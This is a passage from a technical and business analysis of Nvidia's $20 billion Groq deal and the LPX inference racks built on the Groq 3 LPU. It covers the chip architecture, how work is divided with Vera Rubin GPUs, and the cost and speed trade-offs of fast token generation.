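Reuters' reporting supports Huang's account. The slow answers OpenAI complained about were especially noticeable in Codex, its coding product, and one source said OpenAI's staff blamed some of Codex's weakness on Nvidia's GPUs. On 30 January Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that customers using its coding models would "put a big premium on speed for coding work". Programmers lose time at every step when they have to wait for an agent to write and test code. Altman added that speed matters less to casual users of ChatGPT.

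According to the same report, Nvidia approached both Groq and Cerebras about a possible acquisition as OpenAI's dissatisfaction became clear. Cerebras declined and signed its own deal with OpenAI, announced in January 2026. The two startups had different chips, staff and software, but both used large amounts of SRAM to produce answers quickly. If Nvidia was willing to buy either, it probably wanted fast inference more than anything particular to Groq. The account of these approaches comes from anonymous sources, so it is weaker evidence than a document.

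Groq's sales are the main reason to doubt this explanation. Groq had sold very fast inference for years but still had to cut its revenue forecast by three-quarters, which would be surprising if customers would pay a large premium for speed. A shortage of data-centre space may explain some of the cut. Groq's old chip probably contributed too, since running a large model on hundreds of first-generation LPUs was expensive. Demand also seems to have changed quickly, as coding agents became more important to OpenAI during 2025. Nvidia was therefore betting on a market that Groq had not yet shown to be large.

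### Keeping Groq from OpenAI

One of Reuters' sources said the Nvidia deal ended OpenAI's talks with Groq. Warren and Blumenthal treat this as evidence of harm to competition, and add that OpenAI later agreed to buy 3 gigawatts of dedicated inference capacity from Nvidia. At BofA Securities' estimate of $25 billion of Nvidia accelerators per gigawatt, that order would be worth about $75 billion. Keeping a customer that large could easily justify the $20 billion price.

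But a single source described the deal's effect on the talks, not Nvidia's intention. OpenAI also bought fast chips from Cerebras, so losing Groq did not leave it dependent on Nvidia. It wanted such chips for only about a tenth of its inference, and a tenth of the 3-gigawatt order would be $7.5 billion, less than half of what Nvidia paid. OpenAI's total need for inference is larger than one order, but Nvidia would still have had to value something besides the sales Groq might have taken from it.

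Nvidia probably cared more about offering OpenAI a fast chip than about keeping OpenAI from buying Groq's. OpenAI was not satisfied with GPUs alone, and removing one alternative would not have changed that. With Groq's design, Nvidia could sell OpenAI a fast chip along with the GPUs it was already buying. The two motives are hard to tell apart, because the same deal gave Nvidia the technology and took it away from a potential competitor for OpenAI's orders.

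### Hiring the engineers

Nvidia hired nearly all of Groq's staff, and the terms gave them a financial reason to stay. According to w.media's *Nvidia licenses Groq’s tech for AI inference in US$ 20 billion deal* (2026), Ross is now chief software architect. His expertise is relevant because the LPU depends heavily on its compiler. Another company with a licence but without these engineers would struggle to use the chip well, let alone design its successor.

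The hiring and the goodwill in Nvidia's accounts are both on record, so this explanation is better documented than most. But the accounts don't show how much Nvidia paid for the engineers, because goodwill combines their value with every other expected benefit. Even if the staff accounted for only half of the goodwill, Nvidia would have paid $7.2 billion for them, eleven times what Microsoft paid Inflection for a licence and most of its staff.

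Wanting Groq's engineers also doesn't explain why Nvidia put Groq's existing chip on sale so quickly. A company that mainly wanted compiler engineers could have assigned them to its GPUs and dropped the LPU. Instead, Nvidia is selling the LPU, which it had no part in designing, and is working on the next generation. Its approach to Cerebras also suggests that talent wasn't the main aim, because Cerebras's engineers had built a different compiler for a different chip. Nvidia most likely wanted Groq's engineers mainly to develop the product.

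### Extra supply from Samsung

Patel and colleagues argue that the chip was also attractive because Nvidia can sell it without making fewer GPUs. Shortages of HBM and of capacity on TSMC's 3-nanometre production lines limit Nvidia's GPU output, and the Groq 3 LPU uses neither. Samsung makes it on a 4-nanometre process with spare capacity, and it needs no advanced packaging.

Groq had chosen Samsung well before Nvidia became involved. Samsung was struggling to find customers for its most advanced processes, so it offered Groq good terms and help with the design. It also invested in Groq in August 2024 and again in September 2025. Nvidia therefore took over a chip design already fitted to Samsung's factory. Moving a GPU there would have taken a lot of new engineering, and the GPU would still have needed HBM.

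The extra supply could pay for the deal fairly quickly. If LPUs earn the same gross margin as Nvidia's other products, about 75%, sales of $23 billion would produce enough gross profit to cover the $17 billion. Those sales would equal about a fifth of Nvidia's revenue in the October 2026 quarter. The calculation leaves out development costs and assumes that customers buy LPUs in addition to GPUs, not instead of them.

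The facts about manufacturing are well established, but the claim that they motivated Nvidia comes from outside analysts, who published it three months after the deal. Nvidia's approach to Cerebras again suggests another priority, because TSMC makes Cerebras' chips, and buying that company would not have given Nvidia access to Samsung's factory. Extra supply more likely helped justify the Groq deal than prompted Nvidia to look for an SRAM chip.

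LPUs also can't do much to relieve the GPU shortage. Each one does about a quarter as much 8-bit arithmetic as a GPU in a GB200 and has far less memory, so Nvidia sells them to work beside GPUs. Their supply advantage may last only one generation. Groq had already planned to move its fourth chip to TSMC, and Patel and colleagues expect Nvidia to do the same, using a 3-nanometre process and advanced packaging. That chip would draw on the same scarce capacity as Nvidia's GPUs.

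## How does LPX work beside Nvidia's GPUs?

LPX takes over some or all of decode, the phase when a GPU's arithmetic units are mostly idle. The GPUs keep the work that needs a large memory. Nvidia offers three ways to divide a request between the two kinds of rack. They differ in what must fit in the LPUs' small memories and in how often data must move between the racks.

### The LP30 chip

The Groq 3 LPU, or LP30, performs about 1,200 trillion 8-bit operations a second and has no HBM. At 150 TB/s, it could read its entire 500 MB of SRAM in 3.3 microseconds (millionths of a second), while a Rubin GPU needs 15 milliseconds to read all its HBM.

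The LPU also needs far fewer simultaneous users than a GPU to keep its arithmetic units busy. By Erdil's formula, arithmetic becomes the limit at four requests for an LPU with one-byte weights and 208 for a Rubin GPU with two-byte weights. An LPU therefore wastes little capacity when serving a few users, but adding more doesn't make its tokens cheaper, whereas on a GPU it does.

The chip has four kinds of unit, which Nvidia described in March. Matrix units multiply inputs by weights, vector units do simpler arithmetic, switch units rearrange data, and memory units hold the SRAM. StorageReview explains that data moves sideways through the chip one step per clock cycle, while instructions enter from the top and bottom edges and meet it on the way. Data for a unit ten steps away therefore always arrives ten cycles later.

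Every unit works on blocks of 320 bytes, called vectors, each holding 320 numbers in 8-bit format. The clock runs at 1.5 billion cycles a second, so 150 TB/s is roughly 310 vectors per cycle.

### A schedule fixed to the clock cycle

On a GPU, the time a calculation takes varies slightly from run to run, depending on what else the chip is doing and whether the data is in a cache. The LPU has no such caches, and its compiler schedules every step in advance, so a calculation takes the same time on every run, which engineers call deterministic execution.

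Determinism is most useful when many chips share one model. In an ordinary network, before data can move, the hardware has to select a link, synchronise the two ends and resolve conflicts if two chips need the same link at once. Nvidia calls this delay first-bit latency. It hardly matters for a large transfer, but a single vector takes only 23 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) to cross one of the LPU's links, which run at 112 gigabits a second. A delay of 100 nanoseconds would take up four-fifths of the total time.

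LPUs avoid most of this overhead because the compiler also schedules the links. It assigns each vector a route and a departure time, and the receiving chip uses the vector on the cycle it arrives. The data therefore needs no address label, and the links need no hardware to control traffic. The compiler can also route a vector through a third LPU, which passes it on.

This works only if all the chips keep the same time. Each LPU has its own clock, and clocks drift apart. According to Nvidia's May description of the network, the link hardware cancels the drift and software periodically resynchronises the chips.

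The compiler can also overlap calculation with communication in very small pieces. When several chips share a matrix multiplication, each sends its first 320 results while computing the next 320, instead of waiting to finish the whole matrix.

A fixed schedule also has benefits outside the network. The chip always adds numbers in the same order, so the same input gives exactly the same result. Its power use is predictable, too. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA’s Groq 3 LPU Accelerators for Heterogeneous AI Compute at Hot Chips* (2026) reports that Nvidia uses the schedule to request current from the power supply in advance, which reduces voltage dips by 60%.

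This design's weakness is that much of inference is unpredictable. Conversations vary in length, and many models use different weights for different tokens. At Hot Chips, a conference for chip designers, Nvidia's engineers acknowledged that they have to fit this varying work into a fixed schedule. That difficulty is one reason to leave part of decode on GPUs.

### From one chip to a rack

Published descriptions of the LPX rack differ. In March, Nvidia showed 32 trays with eight LPUs each. ServeTheHome's *Decoding the Future of Inference At NVIDIA* noted that Nvidia called this layout preliminary. Patel and colleagues thought it was close to Groq's original server and expected 16 larger trays in production. Nvidia (2026) confirmed the change to 16 trays in a technical post of 2 December, which describes 16 LPUs in each. Both layouts have 256 chips, so the rack's totals did not change.

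In the production tray, eight LPUs sit on top of the circuit board and eight underneath, which shortens the wires between them. Each LPU has 96 links. By Patel and colleagues' account, it uses them as follows:

- 60 links go to the other 15 LPUs in the tray, four to each.
- 30 links go to one LPU in each of the other 15 trays, two to each.
- Four links go to other LPX racks.
- One link goes to a bridge chip, which connects the LPU to the GPUs and to the tray's central processor.

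This accounts for 95 of each chip's 96 links. The 90 that stay inside the rack explain Nvidia's figure of 640 TB/s for the rack's internal network: 256 chips with 90 links each, at 112 gigabits a second in each direction, give 645 TB/s. If each LPU connects to its counterpart in every other tray, data can reach any chip in the rack in at most two hops.

The table compares the rack with the GPU rack it works beside.

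| | LPX | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | 256 LPUs | 72 GPUs |
| Fast memory | 128 GB of SRAM | 20.7 TB of HBM |
| Memory speed | 40,000 TB/s | 1,600 TB/s |
| Peak arithmetic (thousand trillion operations a second) | 315 (8-bit) | 3,600 (4-bit) |

The memory speed Nvidia gives for the GPU rack works out to about 22 TB/s per GPU, more than the 19.2 TB/s the company lists for a single Rubin. On either figure, LPX reads its memory at least 25 times as fast as the GPU rack but holds less than a hundredth as much data.

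### Fitting a trillion weights into SRAM

A model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, takes up 1,000 GB. One LPX rack holds 128 GB, so the model needs eight racks, or 2,048 LPUs, which leaves only 24 GB for all users' KV caches. The two-trillion-weight model that Nvidia uses to project LPX's performance would need 16 racks.

A single NVL72 GPU rack can hold the same trillion weights, at one byte each, in about 5% of its memory. It could shrink the model further by storing the weights as 4-bit numbers. The LP30 supports nothing smaller than 8 bits, though Nvidia plans to add a 4-bit format to its successor in 2027.

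### Why memory speed is no longer the limit

A test from August shows how little time an LPU spends reading weights. Artificial Analysis ran Gemma 4 31B, which has 31 billion weights, on LPX and measured 3,431 tokens a second for one user. The test used a private system that Nvidia had set up before release, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX Enters Full Production*.

Nvidia hasn't published the number format it used. At one byte per weight, the model takes up 31 GB, which a rack that reads 40,000 TB a second can read in 0.8 microseconds. Two-byte weights would take 1.6 microseconds. The 62 billion operations for one token take 0.2 microseconds at the rack's peak. But at 3,431 tokens a second, one token comes out every 290 microseconds, more than 350 times as long as it takes to read the one-byte weights.

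Context length had almost no effect on speed either. The system ran at 3,382 tokens a second with 10,000-token inputs, about the same as with 100,000-token inputs, which have a KV cache ten times as long.

Most of the time must therefore go to everything else, including exchanging partial results between chips in every layer. In a model with 60 layers, 290 microseconds would leave less than 5 microseconds per layer. The arithmetic units also need time to fill and empty, and they rarely reach their peak speed on the small calculations needed for a single user. Shorter delays between chips would help, but even faster memory would make little difference.

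Nvidia has not disclosed whether the test used speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the main model checks them together. It probably did, because drafting software for Gemma 4 exists and the speed varied with the type of text. On a set of coding problems, Nvidia measured a median of 4,767 tokens a second and more than 5,500 on the fastest fifth. A chip with a fixed schedule should take the same time for every token, but speculative decoding is faster on text that is easy to predict, such as code. Some of the difference could also come from how the two tests count tokens.

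If the system did use it, memory speed is even less likely to be the limit. At two tokens per step, for example, each step would take 580 microseconds instead of 290.

### GPUs do prefill and LPX does decode

The simplest arrangement gives each phase of inference to one kind of rack:

1. The GPUs process the user's whole input and build the KV cache.
2. They send the cache to LPX.
3. LPX, which already holds the model's weights, generates the entire answer.

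The KV cache moves between the racks once per turn of the conversation. Each LPX tray has two Ethernet ports that run at 400 gigabits a second, so the whole rack can receive up to 1.6 TB a second. At that rate, Llama 3 70B's cache would arrive in 0.8 milliseconds for 4,000 tokens (1.3 GB) and 27 milliseconds for 128,000 tokens (43 GB), delays a user would hardly notice.

The cache is difficult to fit in the rack's SRAM. At one byte per weight, Llama 3 70B takes up 70 GB. The remaining 58 GB can hold the cache for 44 conversations of 4,000 tokens, or for only one of 128,000. A single Rubin GPU with the same one-byte weights could hold the cache for 166 of the shorter conversations.

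Nvidia also lists 12 TB of DDR5 for LPX. This is the ordinary memory that servers use, and some of it can hold KV caches. But each LPU reaches the DDR5 on the bridge chips through a single link, which carries about 100 gigabits of useful data a second. All 256 links together carry 3.2 TB a second, a sixth of the speed at which one Rubin GPU reads its HBM. A service that kept its caches there would lose much of the speed that LPX offers. This arrangement therefore suits small and medium-sized models with few users at a time.

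### GPUs handle attention and LPX the feed-forward layers

Large models need a different split. Each layer of a language model has two parts. The first is attention, which has to read the KV cache. The feed-forward network, or FFN, then processes each token separately, without any reference to the others. In most current models it computes:

FFN(x) = W₂ (SiLU(W₁x) × W₃x)

Here x is the list of H numbers that represents the token. W₁ and W₃ are grids of weights that each turn x into a list of I numbers, and W₂ is a grid that turns the result back into a list of H numbers. SiLU is a function that pushes most negative numbers close to zero. The network has 3 × H × I weights in total.

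Many large models are mixture-of-experts models, which replace the single feed-forward network in a layer with many smaller ones, called experts. A router picks a few experts for each token. In DeepSeek R1, the hidden size (H) is 7,168 and each expert's intermediate size (I) is 2,048, so each expert has 44 million weights. Most layers have 256 experts, or 11.3 billion weights, and the router picks eight for each token. StorageReview calculates that feed-forward weights make up 97.7% of the model.

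Nvidia assigns attention to the GPUs and the feed-forward networks to LPX, an arrangement that engineers call attention-FFN disaggregation. For each new token, the racks repeat the same steps in every layer:

1. The GPUs compute attention with the KV cache in their HBM.
2. The router picks the experts for the token.
3. The GPUs send the token's list of numbers to the LPUs that hold those experts.
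4. The LPUs compute the feed-forward results.
5. The LPUs send the results back, and the GPUs combine them and start the next layer.

The racks exchange only these lists, not the KV cache or the weights. At two bytes per number, a list in DeepSeek R1 is 14 kilobytes. Nvidia writes that the exchange happens once per full-attention layer. This suggests that LPX can handle a layer on its own when the layer's attention covers only recent tokens, because the cache for such a layer is small.

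The split suits the LPU because feed-forward weights stay the same size, whereas the KV cache grows with each token. A longer conversation therefore needs more GPU memory but not more LPX racks. The feed-forward calculation is also the same size for every token, so the compiler can schedule it in advance, although the router doesn't pick the experts until runtime.

Batching gives another reason. Larger batches do little to make attention more efficient, because each user has a separate KV cache. Patel and colleagues point out that even the feed-forward part becomes inefficient as models add experts, because each expert then receives fewer tokens. If a batch of 128 tokens spreads evenly over DeepSeek R1's experts, each expert receives four, which is about the number an LPU needs to keep its arithmetic units busy. A Rubin GPU using two-byte weights needs 208 tokens per expert, which would require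 a batch of more than 6,600 tokens.

Patel and colleagues also point out that moving the feed-forward weights elsewhere frees GPU memory for more KV caches. The gain is small on a full Vera Rubin rack, where DeepSeek R1's feed-forward weights take up 669 GB, only 3% of the 20.7 TB of memory. The GPUs gain more from not having to read those weights at every step.

The table uses StorageReview's counts of feed-forward weights in open models and assumes one byte per weight.

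| Model | Feed-forward weights | LPX racks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 115 billion | 1 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 225 billion | 2 |
| Qwen3 235B | 227 billion | 2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 669 billion | 6 |
| GLM 5 | 738 billion | 6 |
| Kimi K2 | 1,020 billion | 8 |

DeepSeek R1's weights take up 669 GB, so they need six racks with 128 GB each. A service that runs the model this way needs at least 1,536 LPUs in addition to its GPUs, however few users it has. StorageReview estimates five racks because it divides a file size of 623 GB by 128 GB, but it measures the file in binary gigabytes, which are 7% larger than the decimal ones in Nvidia's specification.

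### LPX drafts tokens for the GPUs to check

LPX can also speed up a large model without holding any of its weights, through speculative decoding:

1. A small draft model on LPX generates the next few tokens.
2. LPX sends them to the GPUs, which run the large model.
3. The large model processes all the drafted tokens at once and compares them with its own predictions.
4. It accepts the draft up to the first token that it rejects, and supplies the correct token itself.
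5. The GPUs tell LPX which tokens they rejected, and the draft model continues from there.

Checking several tokens takes the GPUs little longer than generating one, because they read the weights once for all the tokens. According to vLLM (2026), the project behind a widely used open-source inference program, the method also preserves the large model's output behaviour, because no token reaches the user until the large model has accepted it.

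The gain depends on how often the draft is right. If the large model accepts each drafted token with probability a, and the draft has k tokens, each check produces on average:

(1 − aᵏ⁺¹) / (1 − a) tokens

With four drafted tokens and a 50% chance of accepting each one, speculative decoding produces an average of 1.94 tokens per step. Patel and colleagues say the figure is usually 1.5 to 2.

A faster draft model helps because the large model can't check a draft until it arrives. The table below estimates the speed for one user of Llama 3 70B on a Rubin GPU, with 1.94 tokens per check. The GPU draft model is Llama 3 8B, and LPX drafts at the speed in the Gemma test. The estimates include only GPU memory reads and drafting time.

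| Drafting | Tokens per second |
|---|---|
| None | 136 |
| On the same GPU | 181 |
| On LPX | 227 |
| Instant (upper limit) | 263 |

In this example, moving drafting from the GPU to LPX makes generation about 25% faster overall. Even instant drafting would make it only 45% faster, because the large model still takes more than 7 milliseconds for each check. The draft model can save some time by working on the next few tokens while the GPUs check the previous ones, but that work is wasted whenever the GPUs reject a token.

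The racks exchange only drafted tokens and the positions of rejected ones, and each rack keeps the KV cache for its own model. The LPX rack therefore has to hold the draft model's weights and its cache of the user's input, which together can take up tens of gigabytes. Both fit in a single LPX rack, so drafting is the easiest of the three arrangements to add to a service that runs a very large model.

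### How much data crosses between the racks

The arrangements place very different demands on the network. The next table shows the data that the chips would exchange when running Llama 3 70B with a 4,000-token prompt and a 1,000-token answer. It assumes two bytes per number and the same drafting success as before.

| Work on LPX | Data that crosses | Total | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of decode | KV cache | 1.3 GB | 1 |
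| Feed-forward networks | One list of numbers each way, per layer and token | 2.6 GB | 80,000 |
| Drafting | Drafted tokens and rejections | Under 100 kilobytes | About 515 |

Splitting attention from the feed-forward networks moves only twice as much data as sending the KV cache, but it takes 80,000 round trips, or 80 per token. If each round trip took 10 microseconds, the network alone would add 0.8 milliseconds to every token, limiting each user to at most 1,250 tokens a second however fast the chips were.

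Nvidia's projections for LPX centre on about 400 tokens a second per user. At that speed, a model with 61 layers, such as DeepSeek R1, has 41 microseconds per layer for attention, the feed-forward network and the transfers in both directions. So little time per layer supports the warning by Patel and colleagues that these transfers can become the bottleneck when answers have to be fast. Nvidia's product page describes the delay between the racks as near zero but gives no measurement.

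### The bridge between LPUs and GPUs

LPUs follow a fixed timetable, but data from GPUs arrives whenever the GPUs finish. LPX connects LPUs and GPUs with FPGAs (field-programmable gate arrays), chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. Each tray has two FPGAs, and each FPGA serves eight LPUs.

The FPGAs convert data from Groq's own link format into Ethernet, which carries it through Nvidia's network switches to the GPUs. They also connect the LPUs to the tray's central processor, because an LPU has no standard connection of its own. Each FPGA can have up to 256 GB of DDR5. Patel and colleagues believe the FPGAs also help coordinate the timing of all the LPUs, though Nvidia has not confirmed this.

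The rack's Ethernet ports carry 3.2 TB a second, counting both directions, which is one two-hundredth of the speed of its internal network. This is another reason to send only short lists or tokens between the racks once decode has begun.

### Keeping both racks busy

When the GPUs handle attention and LPX handles the feed-forward networks, a single batch would leave one side idle while the other worked. Nvidia avoids this by splitting the batch into micro-batches. While the LPUs process one, the GPUs compute attention for another, and then the two sides swap micro-batches.

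Suppose attention and the feed-forward network take 10 microseconds each, and each transfer takes 5. A micro-batch then needs 30 microseconds to get through a layer and occupies each side for only 10. Three micro-batches are enough to keep both sides busy, which triples throughput compared with a single micro-batch. Each user's token still takes 30 microseconds per layer, however, so fast links are still needed to keep the wait for an answer short.

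The GPUs and LPUs both stay busy only if their steps take equally long. Attention, which runs on the GPUs, takes longer as conversations grow, while the feed-forward time on the LPUs stays the same. A service with long conversations would therefore need more GPUs for each LPX rack to keep the LPUs from being idle part of the time. Nvidia doesn't prescribe a fixed ratio of LPX racks to GPU racks.

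### Software

Nvidia's Dynamo program coordinates the two kinds of rack. It sends each new input to the GPUs for prefill, directs follow-up requests to machines that already hold the relevant KV cache, and manages the exchanges during decode. It also schedules requests by required speed, so that users who need quick answers don't wait behind slow bulk work.

Nvidia has expanded support for LPUs in CUDA, its programming software, since the launch. In March, it described the LPU as an accelerator inside the existing CUDA system, where a program runs on the GPUs and automatically passes part of the work for each token to the LPU. At Hot Chips in August, Nvidia presented the LPU as a fully supported target for CUDA, according to ServeTheHome.

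Developers can't move every GPU program to an LPU unchanged. The LPU needs its whole schedule in advance, so it doesn't suit programs that branch unpredictably. But it can run more than language models. In December, Nvidia's engineers described LPU programs that correct errors in quantum computers, which requires a response within about 10 microseconds. StorageReview reported in March that Nvidia would at first work mainly with companies that develop or serve large models. These companies have the most to gain from fast answers and employ engineers who can adapt a model to two kinds of chip.

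## Does LPX make inference cheaper, or only faster?

LPX lowers the cost of very fast tokens but not of tokens at ordinary speeds. Nvidia advises customers accordingly. In its *Transcript* (2026) of the March keynote, Huang says he would fill a data centre entirely with Vera Rubin racks if most of its work needed high throughput. If much of the work were coding or other high-value engineering, he would add LPX to about a quarter of the data centre.

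### Why throughput falls as speed rises

Engineers compare inference systems on a chart with interactivity (the speed at which each user receives tokens) along the bottom and throughput (the total tokens produced per second) up the side. Each system's curve slopes down to the right, because smaller batches give faster answers but fewer tokens overall. Nvidia measures throughput per megawatt, since the power supply limits the size of a data centre. Huang puts the cost of a one-gigawatt site at about $40 billion over 15 years, excluding the computers.

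A GPU's total output falls steeply as the speed for each user rises. Shan, Nishball and Quilici's *Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs?* (2026) describes one configuration in which raising that speed about tenfold, from about 25 tokens a second to 260, cut each GPU's output to about a thirtieth, from 5,900 tokens a second to 200.

A simple model of decode explains the slope. Let W be the time a chip needs to read the weights, K the time to read one user's KV cache, and b the number of users. Each step takes W + b × K and gives every user one token, so the interactivity s is 1 / (W + b × K). Total throughput is b × s, which works out to:

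throughput = (1 − s × W) / K

Throughput therefore falls linearly as s rises and reaches zero at s = 1 / W, when reading the weights takes up the whole step. For Llama 3 70B on one Rubin GPU, that limit is 137 tokens a second. Spreading the model over more GPUs raises the limit until the delays between chips cancel the gain.

LPX pushes the limit much further out but has room for few KV caches, so b stays small. Huang explained that a chip has limited surface area, which designers can use for arithmetic or for moving data. According to Patel and colleagues, SRAM takes up much of the LPU's area and matrix multiplication very little.

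### Where each system falls on the curve

TPUs do best at the slow end. Anthropic's plans and BofA Securities' estimates imply about 900 watts of data-centre power for each Ironwood chip and 1,500 for each Blackwell GPU. Applying those figures to the September test by Ibarra and colleagues gives the following 8-bit results.

| Chip | Tokens per second per megawatt, at 20 per user | Tokens per second per megawatt, at 100 per user |
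|---|---|---|
| Ironwood | 10.4 million | 2.1 million |
| B200 | 5.9 million | 1.4 million |

The power figures are rough, and using 4-bit numbers could put the B200 ahead. But whatever the exact power figures are, Ironwood's lead shrinks as speed rises, because its output falls faster than the B200's.

Nvidia's newer GPUs extend the curve to higher speeds. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Delivers Up to 30x Higher Agentic AI Throughput* reports Nvidia's results on AgentX, a SemiAnalysis benchmark that replays recorded coding sessions. Blackwell stayed below 180 tokens a second per user, and Vera Rubin reached about 280. Huang said in March that a Vera Rubin rack could not deliver 1,000 tokens a second because its memory is too slow.

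Adding LPX extends the curve again. ServeTheHome describes charts from Nvidia's engineers at Hot Chips on which LPX improves results by up to five times at the highest speeds. They also show that total efficiency falls as more of the work moves to the LPUs, and that GPUs alone remain the most efficient choice when users can wait. The charts support the claim that LPX makes the trade-off between speed and throughput less severe. Nvidia made a stronger claim in the same week, announcing that the two kinds of chip together are "designed to eliminate the traditional tradeoff".

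### The Artificial Analysis test

Artificial Analysis made the first independent measurement of LPX in August, using Gemma 4 31B, a model Google had released in April. The firm runs the same test on commercial AI services. It counts every model's output with the same tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, so a model that splits text into smaller pieces doesn't appear faster. Gemma 4 31B is a dense model, meaning it uses all its weights for every token.

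Nvidia says both companies checked that the configuration had not reduced the quality of the model's answers. It says the main result, 3,431 tokens a second with 100,000-token inputs, was four times as fast as the nearest alternative, which would have run at roughly 860 tokens a second. Nvidia didn't name the alternative, but ServeTheHome thinks it was Cerebras's CS-3.

Public services were slower still. Artificial Analysis lists 11 providers of Gemma 4 31B, and the fastest, the chip startup SambaNova, delivered 488 tokens a second, a seventh of LPX's speed. The comparison favours LPX because commercial providers have to share their machines among customers, while Nvidia ran the LPX system in its own data centre, probably with no other traffic.

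The test is good evidence that LPX is extremely fast with a mid-sized model, but poor evidence about the largest models, which Nvidia mainly promotes LPX for. Those models need many LPX racks, which would have to exchange data with the GPUs throughout decode. Nvidia also did not publish the system's cost or power use.

### What those tokens might cost

Nvidia has given one figure that helps estimate the cost of inference on LPX. ServeTheHome reports that an LPX rack can generate 11,000 tokens a second with Gemma 4 31B. At 3,431 tokens a second per user, the rack's 256 chips would serve about three users at a time.

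That output allows a rough estimate of the lowest price a provider could charge:

1. More Than Moore's *NVIDIA Introduces Groq LP30 and LPX Nodes* (2026) repeats one analyst's unconfirmed estimate of 600 watts per LPU, or 154 kilowatts for 256 chips.
2. At Huang's $40 billion per gigawatt over 15 years, the site costs about $47 an hour for that much power.
3. Electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour adds $12 an hour.
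4. The rack generates 39.6 million tokens an hour, so the site and electricity come to about $1.50 per million tokens.

This leaves out the LPX rack, which would probably be the largest cost. Nvidia hasn't published a price, but as an illustration, a rack that cost as much per hour as 72 Rubin GPUs at $3.57 each would add $6.50 per million tokens.

Artificial Analysis lists providers that charge as little as $0.11 per million tokens for Gemma 4 31B. That average includes input tokens, which cost less to process, so the price of output alone is higher, though probably still well below $1.50. A provider could therefore use LPX for this model only if customers would pay several times the usual price for speed.

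These figures fit Patel and colleagues' view that LPUs alone are uneconomic for serving tokens at scale but can earn a large premium for speed. ServeTheHome similarly wrote in March that LPX was not a low-cost way to run the largest models. More Than Moore objected to Groq's earlier chips because of power, arguing that they had so little memory that their output per watt ruled out large installations unless a specific customer had already committed to them.

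### The claim of 35 times the throughput

Nvidia's best-known claim for LPX is that, combined with Vera Rubin, it delivers up to 35 times the throughput per megawatt of the GB200 NVL72, at 400 tokens a second per user. Nvidia set out the comparison in a March post, summarised by daily.dev, a news site for programmers.

Other versions of the claim use different figures. In CRN's *Nvidia Puts Groq LPU, Vera CPU And Bluefield-4 DPU* (2026), Nvidia vice-president Ian Buck gives a speed of 500 tokens a second and a model with one trillion weights. Nvidia's product page marks its results as projections and uses a model with two trillion weights, an enlarged version of OpenAI's gpt-oss that exists only for the projection.

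By late 2026, a buyer considering LPX would compare it with Vera Rubin alone, not with the GB200. In his keynote, Huang put the gain over Grace Blackwell in the most expensive price tier at ten times for Vera Rubin alone and 35 times with LPX, so LPX contributes a factor of 3.5.

The speed Nvidia chose also makes the gain look larger. Suppose Llama 3 70B runs on one Rubin GPU and on an imaginary GPU with memory twice as fast. By the formula above, if neither runs out of room for KV caches, the faster chip produces three times as many tokens when each user gets 70 tokens a second. The ratio rises to 4.7 at 100 tokens a second and 20 at 130, and it grows without limit as the speed approaches 137, the slower chip's maximum. A very large gain at one high speed may therefore mean only that the older system is near its limit.

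In August, Nvidia reported that Vera Rubin without LPX delivered up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt at 160 tokens a second per user, close to the highest speed Blackwell reached on the same benchmark. In *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, Nvidia also claimed a 35-fold reduction in token cost, again without LPX. SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed the measurements.

Other tests of Vera Rubin alone found smaller gains. CoreWeave measured ten times the GB200's throughput per megawatt with DeepSeek R1 when both systems ran at the same speed per user. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) put the gain at 5.4 times over a GB200 running current software.

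| System | Compared with | Model | Tokens per second per user | Gain per megawatt | Type of result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vera Rubin | GB200 | DeepSeek R1 | – | 5.4 times | Measured |
| Vera Rubin | GB200 | DeepSeek R1 | – | 10 times | Measured |
| Vera Rubin | Blackwell | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 160 | Up to 30 times | Measured by Nvidia |
| Vera Rubin with LPX | GB200 | Two trillion weights | 400 | Up to 35 times | Projected by Nvidia |

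The factor of 3.5 is Nvidia's forecast of what LPX adds, because its figures for LPX with a two-trillion-weight model were still projections when it published the Gemma test in August.

### Why fast tokens could sell for more

Nvidia's economic case depends on the price of tokens. Huang expects providers to sell tokens in tiers, as other industries sell basic and premium versions of a product. The product page lists the models used in his example.

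| Tier | Price per million tokens | Model | Tokens already in the KV cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | Qwen3, 235 billion weights | 32,000 |
| Medium | $3 | Kimi K2.5, 1 trillion | 128,000 |
| High | $6 | Hypothetical GPT, 2 trillion | 128,000 |
| Premium | $45 | Hypothetical GPT, 2 trillion | 400,000 |
| Ultra | $150 | Hypothetical GPT, 2 trillion | 400,000 |

Speed accounts for only part of the price differences, because the more expensive tiers also have larger models or longer inputs. The step from Premium to Ultra shows the price of speed most clearly, since the model and input length stay the same while the price rises from $45 to $150. For comparison, OpenAI charged about $15 per million output tokens for GPT-5.4, its best model in March, according to the news summary site Briefly.

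Fast tokens can earn a provider less than slow ones, even at a much higher price. On Shan and colleagues' GPU curve, the faster setting produced about a thirtieth as many tokens, so a provider that charged 15 times as much, $45 instead of $3, would earn only half as much from each GPU. If LPX multiplied output at the fast setting by 3.5, the provider would earn about 1.8 times as much per megawatt as it did from slow tokens. This estimate is generous, because the $45 tier also has a larger model and longer inputs, which would reduce output further. Even so, this is why a provider might not offer a fast tier on GPUs but would consider one with LPX.

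Nvidia's revenue forecasts also imply a smaller gain from LPX than the headline figures. Huang divided a data centre's power equally among four tiers and calculated that Vera Rubin would earn five times as much as Blackwell. Nvidia's product page projects ten times as much with LPX. If both figures rest on the same assumptions, LPX doubles Vera Rubin's revenue. The forecasts hold prices fixed, although prices would probably fall if many providers sold fast tokens at once.

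Agents are the most likely use for fast tokens. A coding agent calls a model many times, and each call has to wait for the previous one to finish. Nvidia estimates that today's popular agent tools run at about 60 tokens a second. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps, writes 5,000 tokens in each and then spends 30 seconds running tests.

| Tokens per second | Time spent generating | Total time with tests |
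|---|---|---|
| 60 | 28 minutes | 38 minutes |
| 400 | 4 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 3,431 | 29 seconds | 10.5 minutes |

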